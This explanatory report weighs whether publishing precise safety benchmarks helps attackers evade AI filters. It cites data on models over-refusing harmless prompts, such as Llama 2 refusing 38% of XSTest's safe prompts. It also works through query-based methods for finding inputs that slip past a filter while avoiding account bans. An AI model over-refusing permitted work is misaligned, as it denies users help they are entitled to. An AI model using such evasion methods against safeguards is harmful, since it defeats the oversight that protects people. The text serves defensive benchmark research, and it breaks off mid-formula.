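# Does Publishing Precise Safety Benchmarks Help Attackers Evade AI Filters?

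## Safety filters, decision boundaries and what a precise benchmark contains

A safety benchmark is a set of test requests for an AI system, each labeled with whether the system should help. Developers and outside researchers use it to count how often a system helps with something harmful or refuses something harmless. Some benchmarks concentrate on difficult cases, often by pairing an acceptable request with an unacceptable one that differs by only a word or two. Such benchmarks are good at finding errors, but they also appear to show where the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests lies, and people who want to get harmful requests past the system can download them too. How much that would help them depends on how AI systems block requests and on exactly what a benchmark contains.

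### How a deployed system blocks a request

Here, a safety filter is any component that decides whether to allow a request or an answer. Commercial products layer several. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (the safety report released with the September 2026 model) describes these layers in some detail but leaves out information that attackers could use.

The innermost filter is the model itself, which OpenAI trained to refuse disallowed requests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Models learn to refuse mostly in post-training, which follows their initial training on large amounts of text, and they tend to learn some excess caution too. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied part of the weights of a safety-trained model into a twin that lacked the safety training. They tested the hybrid on prompts to which the two original models had responded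 differently. It refused 19 of 30 harmful prompts from one benchmark, and 11 of 30 harmless ones.

The model works alongside classifiers, which are usually smaller models that sort text into categories. In OpenAI's design, a fast classifier scans every conversation for sensitive topics and passes any it finds to a slower "safety reasoner", which places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. For riskier uses, further classifiers monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it writes, and pause the output while a separate check runs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the monitoring system for the previous generation caught 94.8% of the biology cases in a deliberately hard test set and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

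The outermost layer looks at accounts instead of messages. Repeated attempts at something forbidden can lead to closer review, a suspension, a ban or a stricter filter. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company applies a more conservative refusal boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk. One product can therefore have more than one refusal boundary, and an attacker who tests it too conspicuously may face the stricter one.

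A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Developers use several layers of safeguards because they all expect some jailbreaks to work against any one layer.

### From a score to a boundary

Most classifiers produce a score, and a rule turns the score into a verdict. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a test of a filter called Jev, states the simplest rule, which blocks an input x if p(x) ≥ τ, where p(x) is the input's harmfulness score and τ is a threshold that the operator picks. The decision boundary separates the inputs that a filter allows from those that it blocks. Under this rule, it lies where the score crosses τ.

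Suppose a filter receives 10,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones (these numbers are invented). Its scores separate the two groups fairly well, but with some overlap.

| Threshold τ | Harmful requests missed (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 300 |

An over-refusal is a false positive, where the filter blocks a harmless request. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 stops 25 more attacks and adds 20 over-refusals, which seems worthwhile. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 stops only six more attacks and adds 200 over-refusals. Because harmful requests are rare, over-refusals can quickly become a large share of blocked requests. At 0.5, the filter blocks 190 requests, of which 100 are harmless.

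Developers often choose a target over-refusal rate first. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set the thresholds of several experimental filters at Anthropic to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then paid people to attack them. Their final design has two stages, and a flag from the first, which uses little compute, only triggers a second check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries, against 0.38% for the first generation. Smaller filters do worse. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), on a compact filter for Russian and English, reports error rates of 7.0% on benign messages and 11.5% on harmful ones in a Russian robustness test. The false-positive rate ranged from 1.6% on plainly worded requests to 56.3% on another part of the data, so a filter's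 error rate means little unless the test set is specified.

The threshold matters less than the invented table suggests. Of the 774 prompts in the Jev study that the underlying model had answered, 481 scored 0.90 or more and 214 scored below 0.30. Moving τ anywhere between those two values would change the verdict on at most the remaining 79, about a tenth. Many mistakes have scores so far from the threshold that a modest shift doesn't correct them. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that a detector of harmful requests to AI agents wrongly flagged 91–100% of harmless requests on the same topics, because its training data had contained no such examples. After retraining with them, it caught 98.4–100% of the harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 5%.

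Retraining can reduce one type of error but increase the other. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, compared Astra's safeguards with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, up from 66.2%, which cut misses by about half. But it also refused 4.7% of the benign requests, up from 1%.

### Boundary pairs

Ordinary traffic contains few requests that test how well a filter tells allowed inputs from forbidden ones, so researchers write them. A boundary pair is two nearly identical inputs, one that should be allowed and one that should be blocked. In the standard illustration, from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a programmer asks how to kill a Python process in order to stop a stuck program. Replacing "Python process" with "person" turns the question into a request for help with murder. A filter that reacts to the verb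 "kill" treats both requests the same way, so it gets one of them wrong.

A boundary benchmark is a test set made up largely of such pairs or other borderline cases. XSTest has 250 safe prompts of ten kinds, among them figures of speech, violence in video games and historical events, and 200 unsafe prompts made by minimal edits to the safe ones. Meta's Llama 2, run with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, including 24 of the 25 that were harmless because of a stated context such as a game. XSTest attributes these refusals to oversensitivity to particular words.

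### Policy, labels and behaviour

People use "the boundary" of a filter to mean three different things, and confusing them leads to errors in the argument over publishing benchmarks.

The intended boundary is the line set out in a written policy. Anthropic published such a policy in July 2026 for the cybersecurity classifiers of its model Claude Fable 5. It sorts activities into four categories, from prohibited uses such as developing ransomware to benign ones such as managing software patches, and Anthropic describes it as "current intended behavior" that may change. Intended boundaries also differ between products. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant that share an underlying model but may each have to refuse a different part of the same political topic.

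The labels in a benchmark are its creators' judgement about which prompts a model should refuse, and they may not match any developer's policy. GPT-4 fully refused 52% of the XSTest prompts that asked for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. XSTest counts these refusals as errors, which seems right, but a company could defensibly want them. A clearer example is one of Mistral's models, which failed by XSTest's labels because it complied with even the most unsafe prompts, although this was consistent with Mistral's policy. After learning of the result, Mistral added a release note stating that the model was intentionally unmoderated.

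The deployed boundary is the line that a particular filter actually draws on a particular day for a particular account. Policy shapes it only through several steps that lose information. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a revision in which the company rewrote the rules, built new training data from them and retrained the classifier. The number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model then fell by about 85%. The boundary may also differ from the policy by design, as with the "safety margin" in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which blocks some requests that the company knows are likely benign.

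López-Ávila and colleagues give notation for the gap between what a policy forbids and what a model refuses. Let T(x) be 1 if the policy forbids x and 0 otherwise, and let B(x) be the probability that the trained model refuses x. In their experiments, training changed B substantially while T stayed the same. Training on refusals alone can push B far beyond T. In one run, it raised refusal of the targeted political prompts from 9.47% to 84.75%, but it also raised refusal of XSTest's safe prompts from 2% to 74%. In another comparison, adding boundary pairs to training reduced refusals on the harmless side of unseen pairs from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals on the harmful side fell slightly, from 91.88% to 87.72%.

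An attacker wants an x with T(x) = 1 and B(x) close to 0, which is a forbidden request that gets through the filter. Only knowledge of B directly identifies such requests. A labelled pair gives the authors' estimate of T for two inputs. The allowed twin may well pass the filter, but it is harmless, so the attacker gains nothing. The forbidden twin is useful to the attacker only if the filter fails to block it, and the label gives no information about whether it will.

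The one real exception is in some fields where a legitimate request and a harmful one can have the same wording and differ only in who is asking and with what authorisation. Anthropic describes much of professional security testing this way. A pair that differs only in the stated purpose would show which purposes the authors accept, and anyone could then claim one. How much that helps an attacker depends on whether the filter takes such statements at face value, which is again a fact about B.

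### The parts of a benchmark

Authors can publish some parts of a benchmark and withhold others.

| Part | What it reveals | Boundary concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy (the list of harm categories) | Which topics the authors consider worth testing | Intended, in outline |
| Scoring rubric (criteria for judging an answer) | How much detail makes an answer harmful in the authors' view | Authors' labels |
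| Prompts | Which wordings and situations the authors expect filters to get wrong | None directly |
| Labels | On which side of the line the authors place each prompt | Authors' labels |
| Automated judge (a model that applies the rubric) | A verdict on any new text, in private and without limit | Authors' labels, extended to new cases |
| Per-system scores | Which named systems are weak, and in which categories | Deployed, in aggregate |
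| Per-item outputs of named systems | Which forbidden prompts a given system answered | Deployed, case by case |

The automated judge is harder to assess than the benchmark's other contents because it contains no facts about any company's filter, yet an attacker could practise against it unseen. That practice would be useful to the extent that the judge's decisions match the real filter's.

Röttger and colleagues released all of XSTest, including the prompts, annotations and every model's responses. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card gives scores by category but no test set for its Production Benchmarks, which are built to represent difficult conversations from real use. Those scores measure the model without its surrounding safeguards, so they do not describe the product people use. Scores for the complete product combine the effects of the model and the filter, so they do not describe the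 model alone. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that on one exam for AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% on tasks its safeguards had handed to an older model.

Per-item outputs are the most revealing part of a benchmark and the quickest to become outdated. After an early version of the XSTest paper and other criticism, the Llama 2 team removed the system prompt, and full refusals of safe prompts fell from 38% to 14%. The stored responses then reflected a configuration that Meta no longer recommended.

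Authors can also choose who sees a benchmark and when. They can keep some test items private, as a held-out set, so that nobody can train on them or study them. This also guards against contamination, in which test items end up in training data and raise scores without improving the system. Authors can offer gated access, releasing material only to identified people who accept conditions of use. When their tests expose a specific failure, they can follow coordinated disclosure, telling the product's maker first and the public after a fix or a deadline.

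### Compared with what?

A benchmark helps attackers only to the extent that it adds to what they could learn anyway, which is already a good deal. *SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, found 144 open datasets on language-model safety from June 2018 to December 2024, all free to download. Attackers can also read published policies. Most importantly, they often have query access, meaning they can send a filter inputs of their choice and see its verdict. Fable's classifiers check every user request, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that a notice appears when the system switches to another model. Developers choose whether to show such notices. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had decided to make one set of Fable 5's safeguards visible to users, and apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff". Queries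 can also cost money, because Anthropic bills for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks. Outside testers of GPT-5.6 saw classifier labels that ordinary users cannot see.

Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity uses the same kind of comparison. One of its examples is a hypothetical jailbreak that leads a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but today it scores zero for capability gain because every scanner detects the flaw.

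The effect of publishing each part of a benchmark therefore has to be assessed separately, for attackers and for defenders. How much would that part reduce the attempts, time, money and risk of a ban an attacker needs to get a forbidden request past a given filter? How many errors would defenders find and repair with it that they would have missed using only their own logs, policies and private tests?

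## What defenders gain from precise benchmarks, and how publication reduces that gain

A filter that blocked every message containing "bomb", "kill" or "hack" would do well on many safety tests. Such tests pair blatantly criminal requests with ordinary questions about recipes or homework, and alarming words separate the two groups almost perfectly. Closer to the line between harmful and harmless, the same filter would block novelists and security engineers and allow harmful requests in polite language. A coarse test set contains few such cases, so a filter can score highly on it and still make both errors often.

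AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, have this weakness. Many of their prompts make criminal intent explicit with phrases such as "without getting caught", which few real criminals would type. More than 11% of AdvBench's prompts are also near-duplicates of others. A range of models available in early 2026 gave harmful, usable answers to about 4% of AdvBench and 11% of HarmBench as written, but to more than 80% of each when the prompts were reworded to remove the overt language and keep the intent. Refusal rates on these sets therefore measure sensitivity to vocabulary as much as resistance to misuse. The sets also contain no harmless requests, so a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

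Combining many datasets doesn't solve the problem. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained detectors of malicious prompts on 18 datasets. Six were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a detector could do well on these by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random benign one. In the usual test, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, a detector built on one Llama model had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin left out each dataset in turn and tested on the missing one, the AUC was 0.912, which means the chance of ranking a pair wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, the usual test overstated AUC by 0.080 to 0.165.

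### From contrast sets to over-refusal tests

Language researchers met this problem before safety researchers did. One well-known dataset tests whether models can tell if one sentence implies another. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples where the first sentence implies the second, so a model can score well by noticing those words. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that experts slightly edit existing test items so that the correct answer changes.

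Here, the local decision boundary around an item x means the set {(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}, where y′ is the correct label of x′, d is a measure of distance and ε is a small number. A contrast set is any sample from this set, usually one in which y′ differs from the label of x. No good formula for d exists for language, so experts judge what counts as a small edit. A model passes only if it labels every item in the contrast set correctly. On ten datasets, models did worse on the contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25%. Writing about 1,000 items took roughly a person-week.

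Gardner and colleagues advise writing the edits without consulting a model, so that the set doesn't reflect one model's quirks. They distinguish contrast sets from the adversarial examples an attacker wants, which are inputs edited to change a model's output without changing the correct label.

Defenders can use contrast sets, like any boundary benchmark, to find errors but not to certify that none remain. A failure proves that the model's boundary is wrong near that item, but a model that passes every item may still be wrong on nearby inputs, because nobody can label them all.

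XSTest applied the method to refusals in 2023, and larger sets followed. OR-Bench uses language models to generate harmless prompts that seem toxic. TwinPrompt and SGXSTest, which Zong and colleagues used in their study of refusal, pair harmful prompts with benign ones. *Membrane* (2026), a paper on a defence for AI agents, calls such pairing the established method for testing over-refusal. HarmBench has no harmless counterparts to its harmful prompts, so *Membrane* used a language model to write them.

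Some developers now build training data the same way. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open filter whose written policy has 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the training data include benign prompts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. The smallest version, with 0.8 billion parameters, had a higher average score on seven public benchmarks than open filters more than 30 times its size. Pairing harmful and benign prompts was only one of several changes, so this result doesn't show how much it contributed.

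### What boundary pairs do in training

López-Ávila and colleagues ran experiments that come closer to isolating the effect. They started with harmful political prompts, such as requests for targeted manipulation, and used a generator to turn each one into a harmful paraphrase and a harmless counterpart on the same topic. The generator produced both clear and borderline cases and discarded pairs that strayed off topic.

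They then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on its own outputs, a method they call self-distillation. For harmful prompts, the model learned to reproduce refusals it had written earlier when instructed to refuse. For harmless prompts, a penalty kept its behaviour close to the original model's. The test used 1,539 pairs made from a separate batch of prompts.

Adding about 5,000 of the harmless counterparts to the training data produced the improvement reported earlier. It removed roughly seven over-refusals for each additional harmful prompt the model failed to refuse, but these failures rose by half. Many developers would accept that trade for political persuasion, but they might not for biological weapons.

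After training on refusals alone, the model's average rate of unsafe answers across three general benchmarks of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but the same version refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts. Tests made up only of harmful requests would have shown the improvement and missed the over-refusal. Other harmless training data also reduced over-refusal, but its source mattered. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers from an outside dataset with the model's own checked answers, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% in one comparison and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another, with a modest increase in harmful answers.

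The study covers one topic and, for the main results, one model. The test pairs also came from the same kind of generator as the training pairs, which probably makes the result look better than it is. But *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two Llama models trained to refuse jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection. The attacks' success rate fell from 11.5% to 2–3% on the larger model and from 20.1% to about 1% on the smaller one. Refusals of harmless prompts that merely looked like jailbreaks rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. Adding an equal number of harmless look-alikes to the training data cut these refusals to 30–51% on the larger model and 52–72% on the smaller, but attack success rose by two to six percentage points.

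López-Ávila and colleagues generated their own pairs to fit their own policy, so their gain didn't depend on a published boundary benchmark. But Gupta and colleagues, a three-person university team, took their look-alikes from a public dataset.

### Whose boundary?

Some researchers deliberately avoid the boundary. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, contains 179 requests that every public chatbot should refuse, covering biological, chemical, nuclear and conventional weapons and malicious code.

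FAR.AI, which built the ClearHarm benchmark, had two complaints about existing benchmarks. The first was that many of their "harmful" items are harmful only under some policies. Several datasets include medical advice and arguments for extreme political opinions, which a developer may want its model to provide. Developers may also legitimately set different limits on graphic violence and sexual content, which makes it difficult to compare their models directly. The second complaint was that some requests have both legitimate and harmful uses. Deleting one word from a prompt in the StrongREJECT benchmark leaves an ordinary programming request that any developer would allow, but the answer would still help someone with the original purpose. A jailbreak that rephrases prompts can therefore seem highly effective when it has only turned a forbidden request into a permitted one. In FAR.AI's internal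 tests, many jailbreaks that seemed very effective on older datasets were much less useful on ClearHarm's requests.

ClearHarm measures the worst failures well, and publishing it reveals almost nothing about where the boundary between allowed and refused requests lies. But it can't detect over-refusal. The larger model that Gupta and colleagues trained only on attacks gave harmful answers to at most 0.1% of ClearHarm's requests, a nearly perfect score, but refused 74–84% of the harmless look-alikes.

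Disagreement over policy is common. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) describe an open filter from the AI company Reflection, which they tested on public benchmarks and an internal one. Before comparing systems, they had two language models check the public labels against Reflection's policy. Both models disagreed with the label on 16.0% of the requests. In HarmBench, they disagreed on 100 of 239 requests. Nearly nine in ten of the disputed requests carried a "harmful" label that Reflection's policy didn't support.

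A developer that trained its filter to match labels based on someone else's policy would move its boundary towards that policy. An attacker who relied on those labels would have a similar problem, because the target would allow many of the requests marked as forbidden.

### Comparing systems and checking claims

A filter's average score can hide large differences that precise tests help buyers and developers see. Reflection's internal benchmark labels requests as clearly harmless, grey but harmless, grey but harmful, or clearly harmful. Ovalle and colleagues used it to compare filters by F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the filter flags. On requests, their filter scored 88.8% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model following the same policy, scored 88.5%. When each system could flag at most 5% of the safe requests,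 Reflection's filter caught 78.6% of the harmful ones, but DeepSeek's model caught only 46.6%. A company with few human reviewers would care far more about the second comparison.

Results broken down by category also expose weaknesses. At the 5% limit, Reflection's filter caught 88.3% of requests related to grooming but only 61.1% of those about chemical weapons, where three other systems did better. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open filters and found that the best caught only a quarter of the harmful requests presented as corporate business. A developer who learns of such a gap can write training data for the whole category, which helps more than fixing individual prompts.

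Public benchmarks also let outsiders check what companies say about their own products. One example is the criticism that led Meta to drop Llama 2's system prompt. But even with a public benchmark, independent testing of closed products depends partly on the companies' permission. Young left out commercial filters because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs the AILuminate safety benchmark, has agreements with AI providers that authorise its tests, because sending thousands of harmful prompts through an ordinary account would trigger the providers' abuse detection.

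### How publication spoils the measurement

Once a test set is public, it can end up in training data without anyone intending to cheat. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, reports that its developers searched their training data for the text of public benchmarks. They found that they had trained on the test portion of PL-Guard, which would otherwise have been the ideal outside check on their work. The classifier's F1 for detecting unsafe text in PL-Guard was 0.997, but the developers attributed this to memorisation and excluded the score from their claims. They also found 149 of the 1,000 test items from another benchmark and removed them before testing.

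Few outsiders could have discovered this, because most companies don't publish their training data. Even a clean audit can soon become outdated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that detection methods can find past contamination but can't guarantee that the next web crawl will exclude a benchmark.

Young offers the most direct comparison of how safety filters score on prompts they may have seen and prompts they haven't, using 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate filter on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% to 33.8% on the new ones. The smallest drop for any filter was 6.5 percentage points. Exposure may not explain all of these drops, because roughly 500 of the public prompts were harmless, against only ten of the new ones. A filter that rarely flags anything would lose accuracy on the new set even if it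 had never seen either set. Young's totals can be used to estimate how many of the harmful prompts each filter caught.

| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public (estimate) | Harmful caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82% | 43–50% |
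| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19–27% |

The ranges allow for the ten harmless prompts, for which Young doesn't give separate results. On this measure, LlamaGuard-3-8B hardly changed, and its 26-point drop in accuracy came almost entirely from the different mix of prompts. The three filters that did best on public prompts got much worse, losing about 30 to 60 points.

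Contamination would produce that pattern, but so could other causes. Young wrote the new prompts to be harder, placing harmful requests in plausible professional settings. A filter can also overfit to the style of public benchmarks without having seen the test items, since Fomin's detectors lost accuracy on unfamiliar datasets even though Fomin knew exactly what they had trained on. Young accepts that we can't tell from the data which of these causes is responsible. Whatever the cause, someone choosing a filter can learn little from its public score about how it will handle an unfamiliar attack.

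The results from Ovalle and colleagues also suggest that public sets are becoming less able to separate good filters from mediocre ones. With the original labels, Reflection's filter and a smaller competitor, Shieldstral, had almost the same average F1 on public requests, 81.6% and 81.9%. With the disputed labels removed, the scores were 94.1% and 87.4%. On the internal benchmark, they were 88.8% and 73.5%. The internal comparison favours Reflection's filter, because Reflection also wrote the policy and the test. Still, several systems scored above 95% on some of the public sets once the disputed labels were removed, which leaves little room to measure improvement.

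Keeping some test items private prevents only some score inflation. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies the ways scores become inflated according to which countermeasure each one defeats, and concludes that a private test set prevents only one of them. An AI agent with web access, for instance, may still come across test material during the test.

### Public judges and the BenchRisk scores

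Publishing an automated judge creates a different problem from publishing prompts. Without seeing any test prompts, a developer can install the judge inside its product and block every answer the judge would mark as unsafe. The product will then get a perfect safety score, even if it still gives harmful answers that the judge mistakes for safe ones.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists this among 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users, identified in a review of 26 benchmarks. Its scoring system, BenchRisk, uses methods from engineering risk management. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1, and its risk is the product of the two. A benchmark earns points for the risk its precautions remove by reducing severity, likelihood or both. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often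 as they like has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts this, which the reviewers estimate reduces the likelihood by 0.7, to 0.3, so it earns 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up the points in five areas and converts each total to a scale from 0 to 100.

One of those areas is longevity, or how well a benchmark will keep its value over time. MLCommons reports a median longevity score of 5 for the 26 benchmarks. AILuminate, which keeps its prompts and judge private, scored 75. The next highest was the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, with 52. The public version scored 9, although the two versions scored similarly in the other four areas.

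These scores are good evidence that most benchmarks have little protection against contamination, but they rate precautions and don't measure how quickly a boundary benchmark loses its value. BenchRisk awards longevity points largely for confidentiality, so an open benchmark will score poorly almost by definition. The severity and likelihood values are expert estimates, and five reviewers who scored the same benchmark separately reached only moderate agreement. At least one BenchRisk author also worked on AILuminate. McGregor and colleagues checked whether AI systems took longer to master benchmarks with higher longevity scores, but they had data on only seven and considered that too few for a conclusion. XSTest isn't among the 26 benchmarks scored.

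### The case for full openness

McGregor and colleagues don't think every benchmark should become private. Researchers need to reproduce one another's results, and they use item-by-item data to see where a model fails. People who publish benchmarks for scientific progress may reasonably accept that the benchmarks will stay useful for less time.

Open data also spread the work of building filters beyond the largest companies. In the *SafetyPrompts* review, Röttger and colleagues found that 69 of the 144 open safety datasets came entirely from academic and non-profit authors. Reuse is growing, with 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 taking some or all of their items from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 the year before. Even Reflection, which trains its own language models, drew on public collections for its filter, including OR-Bench. A filter trained on OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, can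 no longer be independently tested with it, but the training may well improve the filter.

Readers also find mistakes in published benchmarks. FAR.AI's criticism of older benchmarks and Reflection's discovery of disputed labels both required access to the items. *HaloGuard* concludes that most of the harmful prompts its filter apparently missed were labelling errors in the benchmarks. A developer has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but anyone can check it because the benchmarks are public. With a private benchmark, users have to trust the operator to find such errors. MLCommons tries to reduce this problem by publishing its methods while keeping its prompts confidential.

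The contamination evidence doesn't defeat these arguments, because training on published pairs can still improve a filter even though it makes the pairs less useful for measurement. It may even make the published items less useful to attackers, since a filter is more likely to block a harmful prompt that its developer has already trained it on. The harm is false confidence, mainly among people who choose a filter by its public score, and especially in small organisations without their own tests. Publishing benchmarks helps those organisations build filters but makes it harder for them to judge the ones they buy.

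Defenders can restore much of the lost measurement by writing new test items. For ordinary language this takes little work, if one person-week per 1,000 items is still a fair guide. Boundary pairs in biology or cybersecurity take more work because only specialists can label them reliably, so defenders in those fields have the most to lose when a good private test becomes public.

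## How much boundary information saves an attacker in theory

An attacker with query access can keep changing a blocked request until some version gets through, and a published boundary pair can at most shorten that search. Since 2005, computer scientists have studied how long the search takes, mostly with spam filters in mind, and in their simplest models it is short.

### The cheapest input that passes

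Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many queries an attacker needs to find an input that passes and is nearly as good as the one they wanted. In their model, a filter c sees each input x as a list of n features, such as whether each word in a dictionary appears. It returns c(x) = 1 if it blocks the input and c(x) = 0 if it allows it. The attacker has an ideal input xᵃ, for example the spam message with the best sales pitch. Every change makes the message less effective, and a cost function adds up the losses:

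a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. For a spammer, aᵢ would be higher for removing the product's name than for removing most other words. The minimal adversarial cost, or MAC, is the cost of the cheapest input that the filter allows. The attacker knows one blocked input and one allowed input and can query the filter on any others. They succeed if they find an allowed x with a(x) ≤ k · MAC, where k is a small constant, ideally close to 1. An attack is efficient if the number of queries grows only polynomially with n and with the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting inputs.

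Lowd and Meek proved two theorems about linear filters, which give each feature a weight wᵢ and block an input x when w · x > T. Many spam filters of the time worked this way.

When a linear filter's features vary continuously, an attacker can efficiently find an allowed input with a(x) ≤ (1 + ε) · MAC, for any ε > 0. The filter's boundary is flat, so the lowest-cost way to cross it is to change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, |wᵢ|/aᵢ. The attacker estimates the weights by changing one feature at a time until the verdict changes. Then they return to the ideal input and change the best feature just enough for the filter to allow it.

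For yes-or-no features that are all equally hard to change, an attacker can efficiently find an allowed input with at most twice the minimum number of changes (a(x) ≤ 2 · MAC). They start from a message that passes and make it more like the one they want by undoing unnecessary changes and replacing two changes with one wherever the message still passes. The attacker doesn't need to learn the filter's weights. Even deciding whether a particular feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method for it. On real spam filters, the attack usually came much closer to the minimum than the theorem guarantees.

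The proof for continuous features includes a way to find a kind of boundary pair. The attacker takes the blocked input and changes its features one by one to match the allowed input. At some point the verdict has to flip, and the inputs just before and after the flip differ in only one feature. Finding them takes at most n queries. Testing the halfway point each time would take only about log₂ n, or 15 for the 23,000-word dictionary in Lowd and Meek's tests. So in this model, an attacker with query access can find a boundary pair for the actual filter with few queries, and a published pair of the same kind saves only those queries.

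Some filters are much harder to search. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that allows only two inputs. An attacker who knows the less useful one can find the other only by a lucky guess or by a search whose length grows exponentially with n. Publishing the more useful input would spare the attacker that search, but such a filter is more like a password check than a system for judging content.

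### Evasion without a map

Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features reconstructs the filter's weights before evading the filter. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that attackers can skip the reconstruction for a broader class of filters that includes linear ones. In this class, either the blocked region or the allowed region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

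Suppose the blocked region is convex. The attacker picks a cost C and tests the 2n inputs that reach that cost by moving just one of the n features up or down. If the filter blocks all of them, convexity implies that it blocks every input with a cost of C or less, so the attacker tries a higher C. If it allows one, the attacker has a working input at cost C and can try a lower one. Each round narrows the range in which the MAC can lie, and the search takes at most 2nL queries, where L is the number of rounds. With 1,000 features, a MAC known to lie between 1 and 100, and an attacker who will accept a cost 10% above the minimum, L is 6 and the search takes at most 12,000 queries. No method can guarantee success with fewer than 1,000 queries. Reconstructing the boundary of a general convex region takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with n.

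These results are sensitive to their assumptions. If the allowed region is convex instead of the blocked region, the best method Nelson and colleagues give needs on the order of n⁵ queries for n features, or about 10¹⁵ for 1,000 features, which is efficient in theory but impractical. If the attacker measures the size of a change by straight-line distance instead of adding up the changes to each feature, even a convex blocked region can require exponentially many queries.

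An attacker may be able to evade a filter with only one point in the right place, without reconstructing the whole boundary, so a benchmark that reveals only scattered points can still help. But a benchmark that covers the boundary thoroughly isn't much more dangerous than one that happens to include that point. A defender who wants to correct the whole filter can use all of the coverage, while most of it is useless to an attacker with a single request in mind.

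### One threshold and a ban

A filter with one feature shows how much a pair can save. Suppose it scores each request between 0 and 1 and allows those below a threshold b, which the attacker doesn't know. Higher-scoring requests are more useful to the attacker, who wants one that passes and scores within 0.001 of b.

An attacker who can only watch other people's requests has to wait for one that scores just below b. If the scores are spread evenly, the highest-scoring allowed request among N examples will be about 1/N below b on average, so the attacker needs on the order of 1,000 examples to get the average gap down to 0.001. To be 95% sure of a gap that small, they need about 3,000.

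An attacker who can choose queries tests 0.5 first, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the verdict. Each query halves the range that could contain b. Ten queries are enough, because they shrink the range by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

If someone has published two requests that lie on either side of b and within 0.001 of each other, the attacker needs no queries and can send the lower one.

The same pair therefore saves about 1,000 observations or 10 queries, depending on what the attacker could do without it. It saves less if the attacker can accept a score further from b. Finding one within 0.1 of b, for example, would take four queries.

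Ten queries sounds trivial, but the filter will block about half of them. Suppose the operator bans accounts after a few blocked requests. The attacker can adapt by approaching b more cautiously from below, which takes more queries but gets fewer of them blocked. If they can afford k blocked queries, m queries in total can distinguish at most

C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,k)

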